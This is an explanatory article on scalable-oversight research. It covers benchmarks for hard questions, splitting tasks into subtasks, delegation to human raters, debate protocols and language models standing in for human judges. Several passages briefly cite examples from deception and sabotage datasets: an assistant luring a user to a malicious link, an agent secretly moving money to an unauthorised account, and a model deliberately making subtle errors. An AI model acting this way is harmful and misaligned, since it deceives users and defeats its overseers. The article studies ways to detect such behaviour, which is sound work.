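GPQA is designed to be difficult for non-experts even when they have internet access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled non-experts who could search the web scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. Specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect.

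This is a real gap in expertise, but it may make the questions harder to decompose. If half an hour of searching doesn't help a capable person, she may not be able to judge the parts of a question either. The specialists' mistakes also raise doubts about the answer key. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, reduces these doubts by keeping only questions that both expert checkers got right. It also keeps only questions that most non-experts got wrong, but some of those non-experts were probably unlucky, so new participants may do better and the gap may shrink.

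### How much room is left?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer from up to three unaided people and of the model's most common answer across 20 attempts.

| Dataset | Subject | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
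| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Facts to look up | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Hidden Agenda | Detecting deception | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Detecting deception | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| QuALITY, hard subset | Long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning tasks | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| SHADE-Arena | Detecting sabotage by AI agents | 42.2% | 57.8% |
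| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |

QuALITY, GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench come closest to what a testbed needs with this model as the expert, because the model scores about 20 to 32 points higher than people but still makes many mistakes. On Hidden Agenda, people answer one more question out of 60 correctly than the model does, so the gap is negligible.

Humanity's Last Exam has plenty of room for improvement, but GPT-5-mini answered only 17 of the 88 test questions correctly, so it would usually have no correct answer to give the judge. A stronger model would be a better expert on this benchmark and would make fewer errors on GPQA. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, compared with GPT-5-mini's 68.2% on this sample. Much stronger models than GPT-5-mini have since appeared, so the table probably overstates how much room for improvement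 is left.

Even very hard benchmarks can quickly come to leave less room for improvement. In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggested testing debate on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. That July, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier, but later models have scored well above that.

Xu and colleagues dropped SimpleQA Verified from their main experiments because the model answered 98.3% of the questions correctly. It made three mistakes in 180 questions, so collecting 100 mistakes would take about 6,000 questions. Combining people with the model could improve accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

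A saturated benchmark, on which the expert gets almost every question right, can still test a weak judge. Researchers know the right answers, so they can tell the expert to defend a wrong one and see whether the judge believes it. But an expert told to defend a wrong answer isn't mistaken about it. When an expert is mistaken, an opposing expert with similar training may share the mistake, and neither will point it out to the judge. To study how often this happens, researchers need questions that the expert gets wrong more often.

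Leakage makes the scores harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may have seen some of these public questions in training. The human participants may also have had an unintended advantage. Individual participants scored 38.3% on GPQA Diamond, about as well as the skilled non-experts in the GPQA study did on the easier full set. Some may have found the answers online or asked a chatbot, but this is only a guess.

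### Benchmarks for comparing protocols

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built a benchmark specifically for comparing oversight protocols. Their software can run any protocol written in a standard form on any labelled set of questions, and users can choose which models act as expert and judge. It calculates the agent score difference for each protocol.

The school mathematics problems in their trial came without wrong answers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It listed possible misunderstandings, drafted at least three wrong solutions and chose the most plausible. For example, a solution might treat "4 more than last time" as if last time had been 4 more. They discouraged it from using arithmetic errors, because some of the experts had calculators, and asked it to match the correct solution's format so that a judge couldn't spot the wrong one by its appearance.

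For its results, the trial used squared errors instead of logarithms, which become infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero. Multiplying out the formula gives a simple rule:

ASD = 2 × [p(true) − p(false)]

On a scale from −2 to 2, the different versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge working alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

These figures also show that the judge already found most of the problems fairly easy, which is a weakness of the testbed. A score of 1.24 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% before hearing any argument. The best version of debate raised this to about 86%. The trial therefore provides little evidence about questions that are too hard for the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores, since a good average can hide a rare but catastrophic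 failure.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answering by the judge across many tasks, using language models in every role. Whether debate beat direct answering depended on the type of task. A protocol that does best on one benchmark may therefore do worse on another, so researchers need to test protocols on several kinds of questions.

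### What a right answer can't show

One question in HotpotQA, an older multi-hop benchmark, is which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. A reader can skip the apparent first step, identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut, and go straight to finding the novel, because the accompanying text mentions only one person who is best known for a satirical novel.

Trivedi and colleagues show that models gain more from such shortcuts as questions require more steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps only about 66% of the time, so it does better by skipping to the last step if it can answer that step alone 70% of the time.

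Judges can also be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers, following the evidence correctly on 60% of questions and guessing on the rest. She is right 80% of the time, but a quarter of her correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

Researchers can test whether a judge relies on the evidence by removing some of it. A larger version of MuSiQue, with about 50,000 questions, pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones that lack a necessary paragraph. A judge who is equally confident about both wasn't relying on that paragraph. Researchers can also compare the judge's verdict on each step with the published answer to that step. These checks are much harder on GPQA or QuALITY, where the key gives only the final answer.

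The pattern of mistakes matters as well, especially if the verdicts will train a model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* recommends measuring how far a protocol would amplify the mistakes that a model already makes. Two protocols might both be right 80% of the time, but one might make mistakes at random and the other wherever the expert is wrong. Random mistakes mostly add noise to training, but the second protocol's mistakes would reward the expert for its existing errors.

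## What happens when a model splits the task?

MuSiQue questions come with subquestions, but for a task such as a flood report, someone has to write them. Ought's participants found it hard to decide what to ask, but a language model can write a list of subquestions in seconds. In some experiments, models also answer the subquestions, so the results measure what models can do rather than what an overseer can do. In others, people answer or check some of the parts.

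### Early systems

In the original test of amplification, a hand-coded algorithm split problems where the split is fairly obvious. In one problem, Christiano and colleagues gave the model a table of 64 numbers, each labelled with six binary digits. The model had to add up all the entries whose label fitted a pattern such as 0??1??, where a question mark can be either digit. A natural split is to replace one question mark with a 0, then with a 1, and add the two sums. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on known answers, because the system had to work out its own training answers. That increase is modest, but real tasks rarely come with an algorithm for splitting them.

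In 2019, Ought tried to teach GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year, to split questions by showing it examples from people. One system divided questions from Complex Web Questions into parts, looked up each part on Google and combined the answers. It got about 30% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for Talmor and Berant's 2018 system. Ought gave no score for the same system without the splitting step, so the result doesn't show how much splitting helped.

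Ought also collected questions that require a numerical estimate, such as the number of cells in an adult frog of a very small species. The example decomposition divides the frog's volume by the volume of one of its cells. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time on held-out test questions, and Ought found that the model needed highly structured examples to learn even this much. A mismatched decomposition can still be correct, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would also work. Ought called the results from both projects weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

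### Summarising books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to a task that people find hard to supervise. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. Wu and colleagues avoided this by having a simple program cut each book into short sections. A version of GPT-3 summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

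People supervised each step separately. They wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries from the model, and the model trained on their choices. Somebody judging a summary near the top of the tree read only the summaries directly below it. Each judgement on a whole book would have cost over 50 times as much, because somebody would have had to read the book. After training on only the first branch of each tree, which had 10 to 13 sections and one summary of them, the model could summarize the rest of the book.

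The summaries were plausible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. The model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for example, starts with his election in 2008 and leaves out his childhood and early career, which the best human-written summary covers.

Somebody who reads only one section can't tell which details will matter later, as with the hint in the story about the farmer and his robot. If both summaries of a section leave out such a detail, the person comparing them sees nothing wrong, and a person higher up the tree doesn't know the detail existed. Training couldn't correct this, because Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary only for its own quality, not for that of the final summary.

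This work is still some of the best early evidence that people can train a model by judging parts. It comes close to the last milestone, a model that behaves better after training on the verdicts. But the program always split the text in the same way, and nobody was trying to deceive the judges. Wu and colleagues also considered it an open question how many natural tasks can be decomposed.

### Splitting questions to make reasoning more honest

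Decomposition might also help an overseer trust what a model writes about its own reasoning. Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that picks an answer because of a hint in the question may then write a convincing argument that doesn't mention the hint. If separate copies of the model answer the subquestions without seeing the main question, the desired conclusion is less likely to influence the steps.

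Xu and colleagues cite *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that having a model split the task can work. Greater faithfulness is useful because an overseer learns very little from checking steps the model didn't use. But faithful reasoning can still be wrong, so the overseer still has to notice the bad step.

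### Longer texts and longer tasks

Models have become much better at splitting tasks since then. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a way to handle texts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the text in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and can call another copy of a model to answer a question about one piece. It uses the results to decide what to do next. The model chooses how to split the work, whereas many earlier systems followed a workflow that people had designed.

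Splitting the task can work very well on long texts. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that a recursive model still performed well on the OOLONG benchmark at one million tokens (words or parts of words), while models that read everything in one pass got substantially worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini with recursion beat the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult long-text tasks and cost less per query.

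The cost matters because a system that splits a task usually makes many more calls to the model. As in experiments with people, a fair test gives the same budget to the method that doesn't split the task. The GPT-5-mini comparison falls short of this test because it changes both the model and the method, and because price is only a rough guide to computation. But the cheaper system won, so extra spending can't explain the result.

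*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same kind of process mathematically. A function Π takes everything the system has written so far and returns only the part that the model can currently see. Applying it twice changes nothing:

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

When one copy calls another to work on a subproblem, it receives only the answer, without the working. If the copy reading chapter 9 finds the foundations clause but leaves it out of its answer, the clause never reaches the copy that called it. Ought imposed much the same limit on its participants, with the same drawback.

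*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively in a way that needs exponentially less context. If each copy of the model can hold an amount of text S, the system can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S. With S = 20 and constants ignored, that is e²⁰, or about 485 million steps.

This is closer to the theoretical result on debate than to a proof of factored cognition. It concerns what an ideal system could compute, and doesn't guarantee that a real model will find the decomposition or that the number of calls will be practical. The parts may also mean nothing to a person. For example, a step such as "update the third entry in the table" is easy to carry out, but a person who checks it learns nothing about whether a flood wall is safe.

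### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the task as far as possible, giving each call to the model a single step. Any of the million calls could fail, so the method, called MAKER, corrects errors at each step. It also discards outputs whose structure suggests that they are more likely to be wrong, especially in ways that other outputs might share.

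An example with invented numbers shows why correcting each step helps so much. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a million steps without an error is effectively zero. Taking a vote among five calls at each step lowers the error rate per step to about 1 in 100,000, which still leaves roughly ten errors over the whole task. With seven calls per step, the error rate falls to about 1 in 3 million, and the model completes the whole task without an error 71% of the time.

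This takes seven million calls. Seven attempts at the whole task would use the same amount of computation, but each would contain about 10,000 errors, and a vote on the final results couldn't fix them. The advantage in this example therefore comes from voting on each step, not from using more computation.

As with Ought's judges, voting doesn't correct mistakes that the voters share, so it makes sense to discard outputs that suggest a shared error. Voting also doesn't protect against copies of a model that all pursue the wrong outcome.

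### Does this help an overseer?

These results are good evidence that splitting tasks makes models more capable. To show that it also helps an overseer, researchers have to measure how often she accepts an answer when it is wrong, and that rate can rise even as the model's accuracy improves. Suppose splitting raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the remaining errors are subtle, so the overseer catches 20% of them instead of 50%. She now misses 8 errors in every 100 answers instead of 10, which is an improvement as long as the errors are accidental. But if a model makes that kind of subtle error on purpose, she misses it 80% of the time instead of 50%.

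A tree of subtasks gives an overseer something to inspect. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who doubts a single fact in a book summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage. This works well for claims in the summary, but not for the missing foundations clause, because there is no sentence to trace. The official would have to search the lower summaries for something that should have moved up, and the clause may have disappeared at the lowest level.

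A more capable model may still help indirectly by listing every place where a 400-page report attaches a condition, so that the official has less to search. Testing whether people use such a list well would require experiments with human participants.

### How subtask delegation works

In *subtask delegation*, the model keeps the parts it is confident about and gives people the rest. Xu and colleagues tested it with GPT-5-mini and 59 people recruited online. It has four steps:

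1. The model splits the question into subtasks, answers each one and reports its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The system flags every subtask with a confidence below 0.8.
3. A person has to answer the flagged subtasks, and may correct the others.
4. The model combines all the answers into a final answer.

For the flood summary, the model might be 95% confident that it has found the recommendation and the costs, but only 60% confident that it has found every condition. The official would then be asked only about the conditions. This uses her time well if the model's confidence is low on the parts it is likely to get wrong. If it is wrongly confident that there are no conditions, she has no particular reason to look for them.

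On average, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and sent 20% of them to people. That share ranged from 49% on FACTS Search, a set of questions that require looking things up, to 0.5% on the QuALITY stories.

It isn't entirely clear whether participants saw the model's answers. According to the description of the interface, each subtask came with the model's answer and a sign of its confidence. But when Xu and colleagues discuss whether people relied on the model too much, they write that participants worked without seeing its answers. This affects how to interpret the results, because people who see an answer tend to accept it.

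### What Xu and colleagues found

Xu and colleagues used delegation only on 191 questions where the model was least confident. They set aside 69 to tune their methods and reported results on the other 122. The table shows the number of correct answers from the majority of up to three unaided people, from the model alone, and with delegation. The paper doesn't give margins of error for individual datasets, so the last column adds a 95% Wilson interval calculated from the counts.

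| Dataset | Questions | Unaided people | Model alone | Delegation | 95% interval for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 34–74% |
| QuALITY, hard subset | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 39–82% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5–48% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 16–40% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1–35% |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0–35% |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0–39% |
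| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0–49% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 22–38% |

Xu and colleagues highlight gains over unaided people of 10 points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). Even if delegation turned no right answers into wrong ones on QuALITY, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in eight. On each of the other two datasets, two changes would do so half the time.

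We can also learn almost nothing about people from the QuALITY gain. The model answered nearly all the subtasks, and delegation scored exactly the same as the model alone. Unaided people did worse than the model, so the score rose when the model's work replaced most of theirs.

The FACTS Search results are more encouraging because delegation beat both people and the model. Answering a question often requires several facts, as in who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Each fact is a separate lookup, and participants could search the web for the ones the model was unsure about. Splitting also gave people something specific to search for in the two successes on Humanity's Last Exam, a question about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about the permeability of textiles.

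On GPQA Diamond, delegation did much worse than either people or the model. Many of these questions require combining several pieces of expert knowledge at once, and sometimes the model answered every subtask confidently, sent none to a person and got the final answer wrong. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the correct option was always listed first, which could have helped people who answered the whole question but not those who worked on its parts.

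On BIG-Bench, the model sometimes left out the hardest part of a task. It translated each statement of a logic puzzle into symbols, but didn't include a subtask for solving the puzzle.

### How the question got lost

The worst results were on the three deception datasets, where people have to decide whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. Accuracy fell to zero, although the introduction to the paper by Xu and colleagues describes this as a gain of zero points. Unaided people answered 9 of the 17 questions correctly, and all nine were answered wrongly with delegation. Chance would produce nine changes in the same direction only about 0.4% of the time, so this is the clearest result in the table despite the small numbers.

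The likely cause is that the model split up the conversation instead of the question about it. In one case, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments. None of them involved checking whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and the model sent none of them to a person.

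This is worse than an ordinary bad split because every subtask can have a correct answer. An official who checked all ten pieces of gardening advice would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, she would need to look at the list of subtasks and notice that answering them doesn't answer the root question.

The confidence threshold couldn't catch the mistake either. On the deception datasets, the model's confidence in its answers to whole questions was unrelated to whether they were right. A randomly chosen right answer had about a 50% chance of being given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence in the subtasks is equally uninformative, delegation will send people the wrong parts.

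Across all 122 questions, delegation reduced accuracy from 35% to 30%. Xu and colleagues also tried using confidence to choose between the delegated answer and the model's own. On the full test set of 952 questions, this was at most 0.3 points more accurate than the model alone. They estimated that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of roughly this size.

### Keeping the objective in view

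Shi and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, changed the method to prevent this failure. In their version, *iterative subtask delegation*, the model first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask relates to it. The model answers each subtask several times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. It can split unresolved subtasks again in later rounds. The person, rather than the model as in the earlier version, gives the final answer.

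The experiment was far larger, with 3,957 items and 416 raters. At least three people rated every item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. This time, accuracy on deception didn't collapse under delegation. On the test items, committee accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0% on Liar's Bench, where people judge whether a message from an AI assistant is deceptive, and from 61.0% to 71.7% on SHADE-Arena.

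That is a clear improvement over zero, but it doesn't show that restating the objective made the difference, because Shi and colleagues also replaced GPT-5-mini with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and returned the final decision to people. A person who reads a conversation and judges whether it is suspicious can ignore irrelevant subtasks about gardening. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to change only the instruction about the objective.

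### More accurate, but worse at catching errors

Across all the items, committee accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with delegation. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The percentages that Shi and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 items:

| | Model right (634 items) | Model wrong (366 items) | All items |
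|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided committee right | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| Committee with delegation right | 565 | 80 | 645 |

The committee gained 72 correct answers where the model was already right and lost 52 where the model was wrong. The losses matter more for oversight, because the model can supply the 72 answers without help from people but can't correct its own 366 mistakes. Accepting every answer from Gemini would score 63.4%, so the committee's 64.5% is only about a point better than having no overseer.

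The best possible result from combining the model and the committee also fell. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either the model or the committee has it, would have scored 76.6% with the unaided committee and about 71.4% with the assisted one.

The effect also appears in SafeAgentBench, where people decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction and mistakes could be dangerous. With delegation, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% on detailed unsafe plans but rose on safe plans. An overseer who approves more plans of both kinds will score higher on a test with many safe plans.

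### Why different mistakes are valuable

People were useful in this experiment because their mistakes differed from the model's. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between two sources in which items they get right and wrong. A correlation of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means their mistakes are unrelated. The correlation was 0.41 between unaided people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

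If two sources have accuracies a and b and a correlation of φ, the chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)(1 − b) + φ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

On the test items, Sonnet was right 67.0% of the time, Gemini 64.9% and unaided committees 64.6%. By the formula, Sonnet and Gemini are both wrong on about 25% of items, so a perfect selector between their answers could score 75%. Sonnet and the committee are both wrong on about 21%, so a perfect selector could score 79%. The committee is slightly less accurate than Gemini but is a more helpful partner because its mistakes overlap less with Sonnet's. If the mistakes were unrelated, the selector could score 88%.

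Applying the same formula to the results for all items gives a correlation of 0.41 between Gemini and unaided committees. With delegation, the correlation rises to about 0.68. Committees that used the model's subtasks made mistakes even more similar to the model's than those of another company's model, so as overseers they add less independent judgement than a second model would.

### Were the pre-filled answers to blame?

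The interface is a plausible cause because it filled in the model's answer whenever the model was confident about a subtask, leaving the person free to edit it. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs and culture, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions, it left none blank. People mostly reviewed the model's answers, although they were supposed to contribute the parts it couldn't do.

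In one case described by Shi and colleagues, people had to choose the better of two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. All three unaided raters chose reply A, which matched the answer key. With delegation, the model had already filled in its judgments that reply B was more empathetic, more detailed and better overall, and all three raters chose B. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the unaided raters. The subtasks mostly restated the model's own preference, so the extra time may not reflect careful thought.

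Another experimental condition supports this explanation. Instead of subtasks, people saw the three likeliest answers from the model, in this case Sonnet, in random order with a short reason for each. Committee accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, almost the same drop as with delegation. Only delegation splits the question, but both methods show people the model's answers, which may be why accuracy fell in both.

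Pre-filled answers can't explain every failure. In one case, the split itself led raters away from an answer that the model already had. Raters had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's own answer to the whole question was right, but the three raters started from different facts that it had filled in, and each ended up with a different wrong director. One of them had seen the right name among the subtasks that Gemini left blank, but rejected it.

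The figures on pre-filling also cover only CulturalBench, and no group saw the same subtasks with empty boxes. The effect of pre-filling is therefore still a hypothesis, though a good one.

### Why the comparison is only observational

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational because they can't show that participants were randomly assigned to conditions. They ran the conditions in separate online studies in July and August 2026. Each person took part in only one condition per dataset, and the groups differed in size. On SafeAgentBench, for instance, 11 people rated items without help and 43 with delegation. If one group had more careful people, its accuracy would be higher for reasons unrelated to the method.

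A software error also distorted the comparison on CulturalBench. An early version of the software silently discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers with delegation, where the interface restricted what people could type. The error accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset until Shi and colleagues corrected it.

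More careful people should do better both where the model is right and where it is wrong, but the central finding is that these committees improved where it was right and got worse where it was wrong. When Shi and colleagues looked at individual raters and gave each dataset equal weight, accuracy rose by 17.5 points where Gemini was right and fell by 10.8 points (95% interval 8.0 to 13.7) where it was wrong. One would expect this pattern if people were following the model. It could also arise if more people in the delegation group had asked a chatbot for help, which the study can't rule out, though there's no particular reason to suspect it.

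A fairly inexpensive randomised experiment could settle most of this. Participants would get the same subtasks but be randomly assigned to see the model's answers straight away, only after writing their own, or not at all. Another group would answer the undivided question. If accuracy on the questions the model got wrong returned to about 36% when people answered first, the pre-filled boxes would be the problem and the decomposition could be kept. If it remained near 22% even with empty boxes, the subtasks themselves would be leading people to the model's conclusion.

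## Can a model take the place of the human judge?

A researcher could run the experiment on pre-filled answers in an afternoon by having a language model play the participants. A *model stand-in* is a language model that plays the part of a human participant, usually the judge. Using one costs far less than hiring a person. The human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or about nine minutes on each. Carro and colleagues collected about 150 model verdicts for every human one.

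Using a model as the judge also solves some problems that more money would not. A model can judge the same claim separately with no evidence, with quotations and with a full tree of subclaims, without carrying anything over from one judgement to the next. Ought, by contrast, had to throw out judgements from people who had seen too much of a tree. A researcher can also swap the order of two arguments and run the model again to see whether the verdict changes.

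Results from model judges are useful for human oversight only if a protocol that helps a weak model judge also helps a person. The two don't have to be equally accurate. If debate beats consultancy by 20 points with model judges and by 5 points with people, the model judges have still identified the better protocol. But model judges may rank the protocols differently from people. They may also not need the help at all, because a researcher can hide a text from a model but can't remove what it learned in training.

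Most direct tests of this assumption use debate, so the results apply only partly to decomposition.

### What the 2024 experiments found

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two copies of a model argued for opposing answers to a question about a QuALITY story that the judge couldn't read. They had three rounds and could support their claims with quotations, which software checked against the story. People and language models both served as judges, so the study allows a direct comparison:

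| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The three conditions ranked in the same order with model judges as with people, and debate had a 28-point advantage over no expert with both. But its advantage over consultancy was 22 points with model judges and only 10 with people, because people gained much more from a consultant than the models did. A researcher with only the model results would have chosen the right protocol but expected its advantage over consultancy to be more than twice what it was with people.

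The study trained 30 human judges over several weeks and kept 21, selected for how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. The agreement between the columns may therefore not hold for people who have never judged a debate.

The study's most encouraging result for oversight is that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. GPT-4 Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo at every level of debater skill.

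*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used models in every role and extended the tests from stories hidden from the judge to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. According to Carro and colleagues, debate improved little on the judge's own answers when nothing was hidden from the judge, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

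The study can't show whether people would have followed the same pattern, but it suggests one reason they might not have. Developers train models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for the models.

### Does the judge check what the critic says?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why debate works with some model judges and fails with others. It uses a form of debate in which a *proposer* solves a problem and argues for its solution, a *critic* agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither side has to defend an answer it would reject, and the judge sees the whole problem. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer argues alone.

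The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids. The score was *macro-F1*. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. The last column shows debate's gain over consultancy:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in points |
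|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. A simpler prompt for the judge halved the first gain to 7.3 points, so the exact sizes of the differences depend on the prompt's wording.

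Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed. With gpt-oss, the judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken, and that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate.

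General problem-solving ability didn't separate the two groups. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles alone but gained 14 points as a judge, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems alone and gained almost nothing. This comparison is only rough, because the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. The study also had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show which condition matters more.

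Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points. False rejections changed little. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

The choice of stand-in could therefore decide the conclusion. A researcher who tested only gpt-oss would think debate doesn't work, and one who tested only Claude would think it works well. To find out which pair people resemble, researchers could measure how well people assess the solutions alone and how often they check an objection. Both need people, but far fewer than a full comparison of protocols.

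### People and models judge the same debates

Carro and colleagues provide the largest recent comparison. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. No specialist checked the statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. Participants chose a statement, read a debate and chose again.

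People in three of the groups answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Two of these groups then had a discussion, but the table shows the answers they gave before the discussion. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) |
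| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The main result is the gain in the first row. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't improve under consultancy, although people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

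However, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. If all 92 people had tossed a coin, the result would have been at least this far from 50% about 18% of the time. The group also started unusually low, at 41%. People who guess wrong and then guess again will be right half the time, so such a group can be expected to improve without learning anything. But if people had only been guessing again, about 14 of the 23 switches would have been from wrong to right, and 19 were. The debate probably helped, though by less than 16 points.

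The other two debate groups make the result more convincing. Across all three groups, right answers rose from 157 out of 324 (48.5%) to 190 (58.6%). Guessing would produce a final score this far from 50% only about 0.2% of the time. This is a rough calculation made after the fact, but it suggests that debate helps people on these questions by around 10 percentage points.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The final scores, 58.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, differ by about 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +22. Carro and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate experiments, with average pay ranging from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

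### Did the models really do worse?

The five large models judged each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. These are their results without any instructions about what to believe, next to those of the 92 people in the first group:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
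| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

GPT-5.2's gain was the only statistically significant change. The p-value for Claude Sonnet 4's fall was 0.068. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate's benefits may not extend to weaker AI judges, but they acknowledge that the models had little room to improve. The models probably knew many of the facts from training.

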